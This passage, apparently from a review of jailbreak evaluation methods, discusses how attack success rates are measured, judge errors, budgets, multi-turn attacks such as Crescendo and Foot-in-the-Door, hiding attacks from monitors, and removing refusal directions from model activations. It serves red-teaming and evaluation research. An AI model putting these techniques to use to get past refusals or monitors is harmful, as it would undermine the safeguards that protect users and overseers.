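Here n is the number of harmful requests in the test, xᵢ is one of them, and cᵢₖ is the k-th conversation in which the attacker pursues it, with at most K conversations per request. The judge J gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Because the formula takes the maximum, a request counts once if any of its conversations succeeds. Suppose a tester tries to get the endings of ten novels out of the bookshop assistant, with up to five conversations for each. If the assistant gives away three endings, the rate is 30%, no matter how many conversations each ending took.

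Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, when the number is the share of goals that the attacker reaches. A team can therefore raise its rate by allowing more attempts at each goal, without improving its attack. Two rates are comparable only if their tests match on several conditions.

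| Condition | What can happen if it differs |
|---|---|
| Set of requests | One set may include questions that a model has no reason to refuse |
| Turns per conversation | An attack that works at the ninth turn fails under a limit of eight |
| Retries and restarts | Each one gives the attacker another chance |
| Judge, with its instructions and threshold | A lenient judge accepts partial answers that a strict one rejects |
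| Model version and settings | The provider may have updated the model, or one test may sample its replies more randomly |
| Surrounding filters | A product may block a reply that the model alone would have given |

An attacker can run several conversations at once, so Li and colleagues limit the total number of messages as well as the number of turns in each conversation. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only the maximum length of replies could also shift the measured success rate by up to 30% when the judge was a simple search for set phrases.

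### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work on automated red-teaming. They built HarmBench to replace them with one set of requests and one procedure. Of its 510 requests, 200 stand alone, 100 are for copyrighted text, 100 come with a background passage and 110 come with an image. They based the requests on the usage policies of four AI companies, and removed or rewrote those that many people would make for good reasons. The target model always picks the most likely next token, so that the same input gives the same reply. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2 judges the replies to all requests except the copyright ones.

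HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model carried out the request or clearly tried to, even if the answer is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule so that a model would not look safe just because it lacked the ability to do the task.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know instead how much a reply would help an attacker. Their StrongREJECT set has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all forbid. Each asks for something specific enough that a person can check the answer. A language model then rates each reply:

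score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Suppose the bookshop assistant says it will reveal everything, but then writes only that the murderer is a person with a secret. It hasn't refused, but the reply might get 0 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing, which gives a score of 0.125. A judge that checked only for refusals would have recorded a full success.

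Such replies are common enough to distort published results. Yong and colleagues had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, most of the replies were empty or incoherent. They then tested whether 37 jailbreak methods make answers worse, using harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training, and ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o. Neither model had a reason to refuse, so any drop in quality must have come from the jailbreak. In both tests, the methods that were best at getting past refusals tended to make the answers worse. However, many of these methods disguise or rewrite a single message, so a multi-turn attack in plain language may do less damage.

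The same paper compared automated judges with five people who rated 1,361 replies to jailbreak attempts, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a judge that searched for refusal phrases scored the replies 0.484 higher than the people did. HarmBench's judge scored them 0.013 higher, StrongREJECT's 0.012 higher, and OpenAI's moderation tool 0.161 lower.

StrongREJECT doesn't settle what counts as harm either. Its formula has no separate term for accuracy, so a detailed, confident answer that names the wrong murderer could still score well. HarmBench and StrongREJECT measure different things, so their rates aren't interchangeable.

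### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an attack on a request has a probability p of succeeding each time, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts will succeed 64% of the time. A model that resists 95% of single attempts can therefore fail on most requests if the attacker keeps trying.

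The result also depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts, 88% of the first half and none of the second will have succeeded, for an overall rate of 44%. Two models with the same single-attempt rate can therefore have very different rates after 20 attempts, and calculating the 20-attempt rate requires knowing the chance for each request.

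Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect in two Llama 2 models. When they made the replies more random, the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily. This happened because more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small chance, and repeated attempts at such requests are likely to succeed at least once.

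The formula can also estimate the success rate per conversation from the rate over several. Meta's GOAT succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 3.1 within ten conversations. If the conversations were independent and every request had the same chance of success, a rate of about 30% per conversation would produce that figure. If the chances varied between requests, the average would have to be higher.

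Comparisons between attacks can be badly misleading when one attack gets more attempts. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method against a Llama 2 model and 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method took the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one got a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

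Simply repeating a request is a hard baseline for jailbreaks to beat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each, and recorded at least one success for 83% of them. In an earlier comparison using the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% and many stayed below 60%, with about 50 attempts each. The judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little.

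The set includes questions that are not clearly harmful, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, so the 83% isn't the share of harmful requests that the model answered. The researchers found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The result is good evidence about repetition but not about how dangerous the model is.

Multi-turn attacks fit the formula only roughly, because their attempts are not always independent. Trying the same plan in a fresh conversation is close to an independent attempt, but a retry within a conversation shares its history with the failed message. An attacker who learns from refusals also has a better chance on the next attempt.

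### Five attacks under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues built MT-JailBench to find out how much the budget and the judge contribute to published results for multi-turn attacks. They ran five attacks on 159 HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3. Three of the attacks, Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door and X-Teaming, appear in earlier sections. ActorBreaker, by Ren and colleagues, uses ordinary questions about related people and events. Chain of Attack plans a series of messages and checks after each reply whether the conversation has come closer in meaning to the forbidden target.

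Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack under two budgets. The abundant budget followed the attack's original paper and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges in total and three retries per turn, with no restart after a failure. In the second experiment, they kept the abundant budget and compared the success rate under each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree. Two of the three, taken from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, returned yes or no, and the other scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. Finally, they combined the limited budget with the three judges.

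| Target and attack | Abundant budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Abundant budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5: Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5: Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5: X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5: ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5: Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
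| GPT-4o: Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o: X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o: Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4o: Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o: ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Chain of Attack's success rate on GPT-5 falls from 81.1% to 45.9% when only the budget is reduced, to 20.8% when only the judging changes, and to 11.3% when both change. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate barely depends on the budget, but on GPT-4o it drops from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges must agree. ActorBreaker and X-Teaming succeed much less often under the limited budget because both normally recover from a failure by starting again with another plan.

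The ranking of the attacks also changes between the two settings. In the original setting, where each attack uses its own judge and an abundant budget, Chain of Attack has the highest success rate on every model except the smaller Llama, where Foot-in-the-Door leads. In the controlled setting, Crescendo has the highest rate on GPT-4o and both Llama models, and X-Teaming has the highest on GPT-5. On GPT-5, Crescendo rises from fifth of the five attacks to second, and Foot-in-the-Door drops from second to fifth.

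Foot-in-the-Door's judge seems unusually well suited to its own attack. The two yes-or-no judges gave similar success rates for most attacks, but Foot-in-the-Door's rate under Chain of Attack's judge was less than half its rate under its own judge. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers who write a judge for one attack may fit it too closely to the replies that attack typically produces.

The three-judge figures aren't the true rates, however. Requiring agreement can only lower a rate, and it throws out some real successes along with the false ones. It also lowers the rates for Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming less, because in these tests they already used the 1-to-5 judge, the strictest of the three. An attack that stops once its own lenient judge records a success may also never get the fuller answer that a strict judge would accept. The experiment shows that the old ranking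 depended heavily on the test conditions, but it is weaker evidence that the new ranking is final.

### When judges are wrong

A judge can make two kinds of mistake, and the measured rate depends on both. Let α be the true success rate of single attempts. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

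expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In a hypothetical example, attacks succeed on exactly half of all requests to each of two models, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For the second model, those shares are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. The second model looks clearly less safe, although only the judge's errors differ. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 80% for both models.

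Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful ones, but rarely made this error with other models.

False positives matter more when the attacker has many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent. With 50 attempts per request, the measured success rate would be 39% even if the model never produced anything harmful.

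*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers ran five single-message attacks on four open models and had people rate 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of one Llama model's replies to plain requests and 58% of a Gemma model's.

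This looks hard to reconcile with the close agreement Souly and colleagues found between StrongREJECT and human ratings. Much of the difference probably comes from which replies people rated. Souly and colleagues included plain refusals, which are easy to judge. In the later study, people rated only replies that one judge had already flagged, and one attack had tried up to 10,000 times per request, which gives a judge many chances to err. The coin flip in the later study's title therefore describes how judges perform on a selection of difficult cases, not on everything a model writes. But these cases determine the success rate when a single flagged reply is enough to count an attack as successful.

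The researchers correct for false positives by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack with the most attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. They also recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request before calling it a success. At a precision of 22%, a single flagged reply is probably a false alarm, but if errors were independent, five flagged replies would include at least one harmful reply about 71% of the time.

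Adding more judges has limited benefit because they can all make the same mistake. For some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human ratings. The three-judge rule in MT-JailBench guards against errors specific to one judge, but not against errors that all three share.

Small judges can err in the opposite direction. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models label the same 900 replies from a Qwen model as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish, using the same written instructions. The share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B to 24.8% for gpt-oss-20b. Of another 900 replies, from a Gemma model, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none as compliance, while Claude Opus 5 labelled 179.

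Llama-3.1-8B still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78.0% of the Gemma replies, because most of them were plain refusals. Similarly, if the bookshop assistant refuses in 80 conversations and gives away the ending in 20, a judge that labels every conversation a refusal is right 80% of the time, but the measured success rate is zero.

The small judges mostly mislabeled compliant replies as "evasion". The instructions defined evasion partly by features such as fiction, role-play or an educational overview, and several of the attacks had asked for harmful material in those styles. This is a concern for testing multi-turn attacks, which often use a role or a story, although Bin Safi tested only single messages. The study is a preprint by one researcher and didn't test judges fine-tuned for the task or judges that give a simple yes or no. Its proposed remedy, reporting how often a judge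 used each label, takes no extra effort and would have exposed a judge that never used one of them.

Human ratings are a better but imperfect standard. Bin Safi's annotators found more compliance than the reference judge, about 27% against 17% on the Qwen replies, and disagreed with it on about half of the replies it had labelled evasive. People and judges can differ because the boundary between an evasion and a partial answer is unclear, and in those cases even careful labelling won't produce a single correct rate.

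### Sample size and chance

Even with a perfect judge, a different selection of requests would give a somewhat different rate. For n requests and a measured rate p, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The interval is widest when p is 50%. Souly and colleagues use the narrower 90% interval, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64, and calculate a maximum margin of error of 4.6 percentage points for their 313 requests. For the 159 requests in MT-JailBench, the maximum margin at 95% is 7.8 points.

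For the controlled results on GPT-5, this gives ranges of about 18% to 32% for X-Teaming and 12% to 24% for Crescendo. The ranges overlap, and chance could produce the 6.9-point difference between the two attacks. Chance could also explain which of them ranked higher on GPT-4o. Both attacks were tested on the same 159 requests, so comparing them request by request would be a more sensitive test, but that requires the individual results. Chance can't plausibly explain Foot-in-the-Door's 69-point fall on GPT-4o.

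Crescendo's results give a rough idea of the noise in these measurements. Its success rate on GPT-4o was five percentage points higher under the limited budget than under the abundant one, a difference of eight requests. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attacker, so the difference may be chance, or the attack's original settings may have been stricter in some respect.

Repeating a test gives a better estimate of the model's chance of failing on each request, but it doesn't replace adding requests, because the set may still be unrepresentative. A judge's labels can also vary between runs. When Bin Safi's reference judge labelled the 900 Qwen replies three times, it gave inconsistent labels to 12.1% of them. The errors largely cancelled out, and the overall compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%, but they might not have cancelled out in a category with only 20 or 30 replies.

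A confidence interval also applies only to the attack the researchers ran. An interval around CYGNET's 0% attack success rate under automated attack would have been narrow, but human testers broke the defence on most requests.

### What to report with a success rate

Bin Safi proposes publishing eight things with any jailbreak rate, including the exact judge and its full instructions, the count for each label, the source of the requests, the randomness settings, and how often the judge labels the same reply differently. The list also includes the share of replies that weren't refusals alongside the share that complied, and whether people checked any of the labels. The wording of the labelling rules is especially important. In Bin Safi's data, decisions made after the first labelling, such as how to treat a reply that explains how to prevent the harm instead of causing it, moved the non-refusal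 rate by 16.3 percentage points for the same replies.

Chouldechova and colleagues add that researchers should define success before they choose a judge, check that answering each request would be harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each target model and each attack. For a multi-turn test, researchers also need to report the budget: the number of turns, retries, restarts, parallel conversations and total messages.

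Reported this way, the Chain of Attack result would be an 11.3% success rate against GPT-5 on 159 HarmBench requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 16%. The attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts, and a success counted only if all three named judges agreed. A reader would still need the version of GPT-5, the active filters and the judges' error rates on GPT-5's replies. The full report would be longer than a bare "81.1%", but another team could use it to run the same test on a different model and interpret any difference in the results.

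## Whether several turns add anything beyond more attempts

In a ten-turn conversation, an attacker gets ten replies, any of which might contain the forbidden material, and nine chances to learn from a reply before writing the next message. The attacker can also arrange the messages so that each one leads towards the goal. Researchers disagree about how much that arrangement matters.

Suppose two customers each send the bookshop assistant ten messages to get the murderer's name. The first uses one conversation to set up the book club, have the host compare the suspects and work towards the name. The second asks for the name in ten new chats, rewording the question after each refusal. The first customer should succeed far more often if a well-ordered conversation gets past refusals, but only about as often as the second if a conversation mostly provides attempts and feedback. In the latter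 case, a developer would gain more from improving refusals of single messages and limiting retries than from training on long conversations.

### The case for attempts

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) take the sceptical view in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*. In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) summarise this view as the claim that repeated sampling may largely explain why multi-turn jailbreaks work. If so, an attacker who kept resending a single-message attack would do roughly as well as one who held a conversation.

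Many published comparisons can't rule out that multi-turn attacks succeed more often only because they make more attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025), which presents an automated attack, reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% in a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradually steering the conversation. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time. Repeated single-turn attempts would probably succeed less often than that, since some requests are harder than others, but the comparison still can't separate the effect of steering from that of repetition.

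Some attacks that are allowed several turns rarely use more than one. In *PsychJail* (2026), an attacker model had up to five turns to persuade each of four target models, with 543 requests per target. Successful attacks took between 1.20 and 1.37 turns on average, with a median of one, partly because the attacker's training rewarded early success. *ADVERSA* (2026) found something similar in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Four ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. The other, against GPT-5.2, came from a change of approach after a refusal. This sample is too small to estimate a rate, but a multi-turn success rate can include many attacks that needed only one message.

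*MultiBreak* (2026) offers evidence that several turns do add something. It allows one attempt per request in each format, which removes the advantage of restarting, and conversations still succeed more often than single-message attacks with the same harmful aims. But a separate program wrote the single messages, and the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that they had already worked at least once. The test may therefore compare conversations already known to work with single messages that had not been tried before.

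### Conversations rewritten as one message

A more direct test is to combine the attacker's messages from a conversation into a single message. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with the 537 successful conversations that Scale AI's human testers had produced. They sent the user messages to four models, first as a conversation and then as a single message in three different layouts. They counted a reply as a success if it scored at least 0.25 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1.

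| Target model | Conversation | Single message, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's main claim is that single messages outperform the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure uses the best of three layouts for each request, so it compares three attempts with one. Individually, the layouts beat the conversation in six of the twelve comparisons and lost in six. They also produced fewer maximum-score replies in ten of the twelve. On GPT-4o mini, the share of such replies fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. Single messages kept most of the conversations' effect, but the answers were often less complete or less useful.

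Some details of the test favoured the single message. The judge saw only the last reply in each conversation, but the model answered the whole single message in one long reply, so the judge saw its full response. The testers had also written their messages in response to other models, so a later message might refer to something the new model had never mentioned. Ha and colleagues found that some tactics, such as building on the model's own refusal, seemed to depend on a real conversation.

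The human testers had already worked out what to ask by talking to a model, and the single messages were based on what they had learned. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the testers could have found the same attacks without a conversation.

### Ordered requests against repeated ones

Li and colleagues compared two explanations. One is that a long conversation weakens refusals whatever it contains, and the other is that the order of the requests matters even when the length is the same. They put 100 harmful requests to four models in three ways. In the direct version, the attacker asked once. In the repeated version, the attacker slightly reworded the request after each refusal and tried again in the same conversation, up to ten times. The ordered version used the Foot-in-the-Door attack, with a limit of ten turns.

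| Target model | Direct | Repeated | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added two to six percentage points, which could be chance with 100 requests. Ordering added far more on every model. This is the best evidence that a conversation has an effect that repeated attempts can't produce, and strong evidence against the idea that length alone weakens refusals.

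It doesn't test the sceptics' claim, though, because the repeated requests all came in one conversation. By the tenth attempt, the transcript contained nine refusals, and a model tends to continue the pattern in its transcript. Ten new chats would each start with no refusals. In the test by Chouldechova and colleagues, most requests eventually worked when they were simply repeated without that history.

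The ordered and repeated versions differed in more than order. Zhang and colleagues describe how Foot-in-the-Door merges several prepared sequences of questions into one. It also repairs the conversation after a refusal. The repeated version did neither, so any advantage of the ordered version could come from the preparation or the repairs as well as the order.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of order. Li and colleagues asked seven small open models a series of preliminary questions, each labelled by how harmful it was, followed by one of 50 harmful target questions. They compared three versions with the same number of turns. The preliminary questions became steadily more harmful in the first, stayed mild in the second, and varied in harmfulness in a shuffled order in the third.

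| Target model | Rising order | Mild questions only | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising order came first outright on four of the seven models and tied for first on the other three, though Li and colleagues write that it achieved the strongest results across all models. On both Vicuna models, mild questions worked just as well, so escalation added nothing. Shuffling did badly on them, possibly because an early blunt question drew a refusal that stayed in the transcript. On Mistral, the shuffled order did as well as the rising one. The rising order beat both alternatives by a wide margin only on Llama-3, where it led by 17 and 18 questions out of 50. On Gemma,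 it led the shuffled order by three questions.

The results also vary considerably between tests. Li and colleagues raised the level in even steps in another experiment with the same method and models. The success rate was 96% on ChatGLM, compared with 74% here, and 68% on Llama-3, compared with 82% here. The set-ups may have differed, but these differences of 22 and 14 points are as large as many of the gaps in the table. Neither experiment on ordering tested a model newer than 2024. Order probably matters for some models, but the shuffling test gives little basis for saying how much it matters for current ones.

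### Whether the result would survive a stricter judge

Foot-in-the-Door is an awkward choice for the main experiment, because its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when MT-JailBench's three judges scored it. If Li and colleagues' 71% success rate fell in the same proportion, it would be about 14%, slightly below the 18% for repeated requests.

That calculation is too harsh. The 86.8% came from Foot-in-the-Door's own lenient judge, whereas Li and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, like the strictest judge in MT-JailBench. The 71% therefore probably already excluded some of the false successes.

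However, a judge that scores all three versions can still make more errors on some than on others. Repeating a forbidden request mostly produces plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The gradual conversation in the ordered version produces long replies close to the forbidden subject, where judges make most of their mistakes. A lenient judge would therefore inflate the ordered version's success rate more than the others'.

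Assuming that every success the judge recorded for repeated requests was real, the advantage of ordering would disappear on GPT-4o if about 75% of the ordered successes were false. The figure is 80% on Llama-3.3-70B, 61% on Llama-3, and only 45% on DeepSeek-V3. Error rates this high do occur. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rejected 78% of the flagged replies, although the very large number of attempts there made false alarms more likely.

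The advantage would probably remain on GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, though it might be much smaller than 53 and 35 points. It is less certain to remain on DeepSeek-V3. Human raters could settle this by rating the replies without knowing which version produced them. They would also need to rate a sample of the replies that the judge counted as failures, because a stricter standard can't correct successes that were wrongly counted as failures.

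### What feedback adds

How an attacker uses a fixed number of attempts affects how often it succeeds. Li and colleagues tested this with three versions of X-Teaming, all limited to seven turns and the same number of retries. The simplest followed one plan regardless of the model's replies. The second chose among several plans based on a judge's scores. The third used an attacker model to read the history and reason about what to do. Their success rates were 54%, 64% and 82% on GPT-4o, and 27%, 34% and 47% on Gemini-3.1-Flash, the most resistant target.

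The later versions also had more plans to choose from, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test of the attack that Ren and colleagues built from ordinary questions, more starting points raised the success rate, but with diminishing returns. Removing the stage that plans a path through the questions lowered the success rate more than using fewer starting points did.

Novikova and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. Their system removes messages that fail to make progress from the conversation the target model sees, but the attacker model keeps a note of why each one failed. About half of all turns are removed this way, and the researchers describe the system as a limited form of rejection sampling with memory. With the same allowance of retries, 36.1% of requests succeeded within five runs when the attacker had no record of its failures,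 compared with 48.3% when it had a record of why each rejected message failed.

If only the number of attempts mattered, the two versions should have done equally well. The evidence is thin, though, because the figures average two tests, one of which, judging by its results, had only 15 tasks. A single task in that test moves the average by more than three points.

The finding also doesn't show that the target model has to see a conversation. The attacker does the learning and could use the same notes to write a series of single messages, each in a new chat. Kour and colleagues' restarting attacker worked in much this way and did about as well as the conversational attackers.

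Novikova and colleagues also reply to the sceptics. On HarmBench, one run of their attack, with at most 20 messages, succeeded more often than five runs of any rival method on three of the six target models, though they claim four in their discussion. The rivals were all multi-turn attacks too, so the result shows that some multi-turn attacks use their attempts less effectively than others. The researchers leave the comparison with repeated single messages to future work.

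*D-Judge* (2026) tests how much feedback matters by corrupting it. Its system rewrites the target model's replies, keeping their meaning, so that the attacker's judge gives misleading scores. Rewriting only the first reply substantially reduced X-Teaming's success rate. An attacker that relies on such scores evidently needs them to be accurate. A human attacker who reads the replies directly might be harder to mislead.

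### How much of the conversation an attack still needs

Once an attacker has found a conversation that works, some of its early turns may no longer be necessary. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested this by removing the earliest user messages and sending the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, with the target model writing a new reply to each.

Suppose the attack reached a score v at turn j. The researchers keep only the last k user messages and call the score of the replay ṽₖ. The effective horizon is the smallest number of messages that recovers the original score, within a tolerance ε:

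H = min { k : ṽₖ ≥ v − ε }

Dividing H by j gives a ratio that can be compared across conversations of different lengths. If a bookshop customer obtained the murderer's name with five messages, and the last two alone would have obtained it, the effective horizon H is 2 and the ratio is 0.4. If no replay recovers the score, the horizon is undefined.

X-Teaming, run on 1,500 harmful requests against Llama-3.3-70B, produced 111 successful attacks that lasted five turns. On average, these attacks needed about two and a half of their five messages, a ratio of 0.51. An attack that needed only its last message would have a ratio of 0.2, so at least some of them depended on earlier turns. The average could mean that most attacks needed two or three messages, or that many needed one and others needed all five.

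Two-turn attacks are easier to interpret because the ratio can only be 0.5 or 1. The ratio averaged 0.73 for X-Teaming's two-turn attacks, so about 54% of the successful ones worked with the last message alone. For TROJail, another automated attack, the average was 0.68 and the share about 64%.

The horizon can look shorter than it is, because one lucky reply to a short version is enough to set it at that length. Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge that repeated replays would give a more reliable estimate, and that the result depends on the judge.

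They also warn against concluding that the removed turns were useless. In one of their examples, the score rose from 1 to 5 over five turns. The last message alone scored 4 in a new conversation, and the last two together scored 5. The first three were unnecessary for the replay, but the attacker may have learned from them how the model responds, or used them to find the wording that later worked. In the bookshop, a customer might need three messages to discover that the assistant talks freely as a book-club host, and she could then open her next conversation with the book club.

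In another experiment, they let failed attacks continue for up to five more turns from their highest-scoring point, with either the full history up to that point or a shortened one that still reproduced the score. Across six target models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the shortened history raised X-Teaming's success rate by 17.4 points on average and the full history raised it by 10.5. If length alone weakened refusals, the shortened history should have done worse. X-Teaming used slightly fewer messages in total with the shortened history, so extra attempts don't explain the larger gain. The gain for ActorBreaker is harder to interpret, because checking the shortened histories took more messages than using them saved.

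### Finding, replaying and hiding an attack

The dispute comes partly from treating three questions as one, though each needs its own experiment. The questions are whether several turns help an attacker find an attack, whether the attack still needs those turns to work on the target model when the attacker repeats it, and whether spreading the attack over several turns hides its purpose from a monitor.

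To test whether several turns help in finding an attack, researchers would need to separate what the attacker learns from what the target model receives as input. A suitable test would have four versions, all using the same attacker model, harmful requests, judge and total number of replies.

| | Target sees the earlier exchanges | Target sees only the current message |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker learns from earlier replies | Adaptive conversation | New chat each time, with messages revised after each failure |
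| Attacker learns nothing | Fixed script | The same single-message attack, sent repeatedly |

If the two columns had equal success rates, the conversation itself would add nothing, and Yang and colleagues would be right about the target model. A difference between the rows would show how much feedback helps. Each existing experiment covers only part of this table. Li and colleagues' repeated requests fit neither cell in the right column, because the target could see its earlier refusals.

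Replay needs a different test, because the attacker has already done the searching. Researchers could run the full and shortened versions of successful attacks many times each and compare success rates, instead of looking for one replay that works. The full version is needed as a control because it may also fail when the model writes new replies. Researchers could also replace the early turns with harmless conversation of the same length. If that worked as well as the original, the content of those turns would not matter.

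The evidence on hiding is the weakest of the three. Ha and colleagues tested their attacks on Llama Guard, which rated 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, compared with 56.6% to 58.5% of the single-message versions, depending on the layout. With one attempt each, then, the conversations got through more often. Ha and colleagues conclude that single messages evade such filters better, but this is true only if each attack is tried in all three layouts and counted when any of them gets through, which raises the rate to 71.0%.

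To measure concealment properly, researchers could show a monitor the same successful attacks one turn at a time, as whole conversations and as single messages, along with harmless material in each form. They would then compare how many attacks the monitor caught in each form at the same false alarm rate. Multiple turns might be unnecessary for replaying an attack but still help hide it. For example, a bookshop customer might know one blunt message that would make the assistant name the murderer, but if the shop's filter blocked that message, she would still need the multi-turn book club conversation.

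## What changes inside the model as a conversation goes on

Experiments on ordering and replay compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers can also record a model's internal calculations and see how they change from turn to turn, but only if its parameters are public. Most of the models studied this way are small. The proposed explanations for why multi-turn jailbreaks work are that the model comes to represent the conversation as harmless, that its early instructions or trained character have less effect over time, and that refusals depend too heavily on the first words of a reply.

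### Directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers treat a list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, where a direction can correspond to a concept such as sentiment.

For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and subtracted the average activations:

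r = mean(h | harmful) − mean(h | harmless)

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer and token. If each activation had only two numbers, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), r would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. A new text's score is how far its activations lie along r. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, does a similar job.

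A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model is running. Removing the direction r from 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, made them refuse far fewer harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. This is causal evidence that the direction affects refusal, although the tests used single requests and models from 2024 or earlier.

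One direction doesn't account for every refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. Adding these directions had similar effects on behaviour, but removing them left other components of refusal in place.

Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so a direction found by comparing harmful with harmless requests could represent harm, refusal or both. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares refused with non-refused requests instead. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the last token of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last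 of the formatting tokens that follow it grouped mainly by whether the model refused. Leaving out those formatting tokens cut Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

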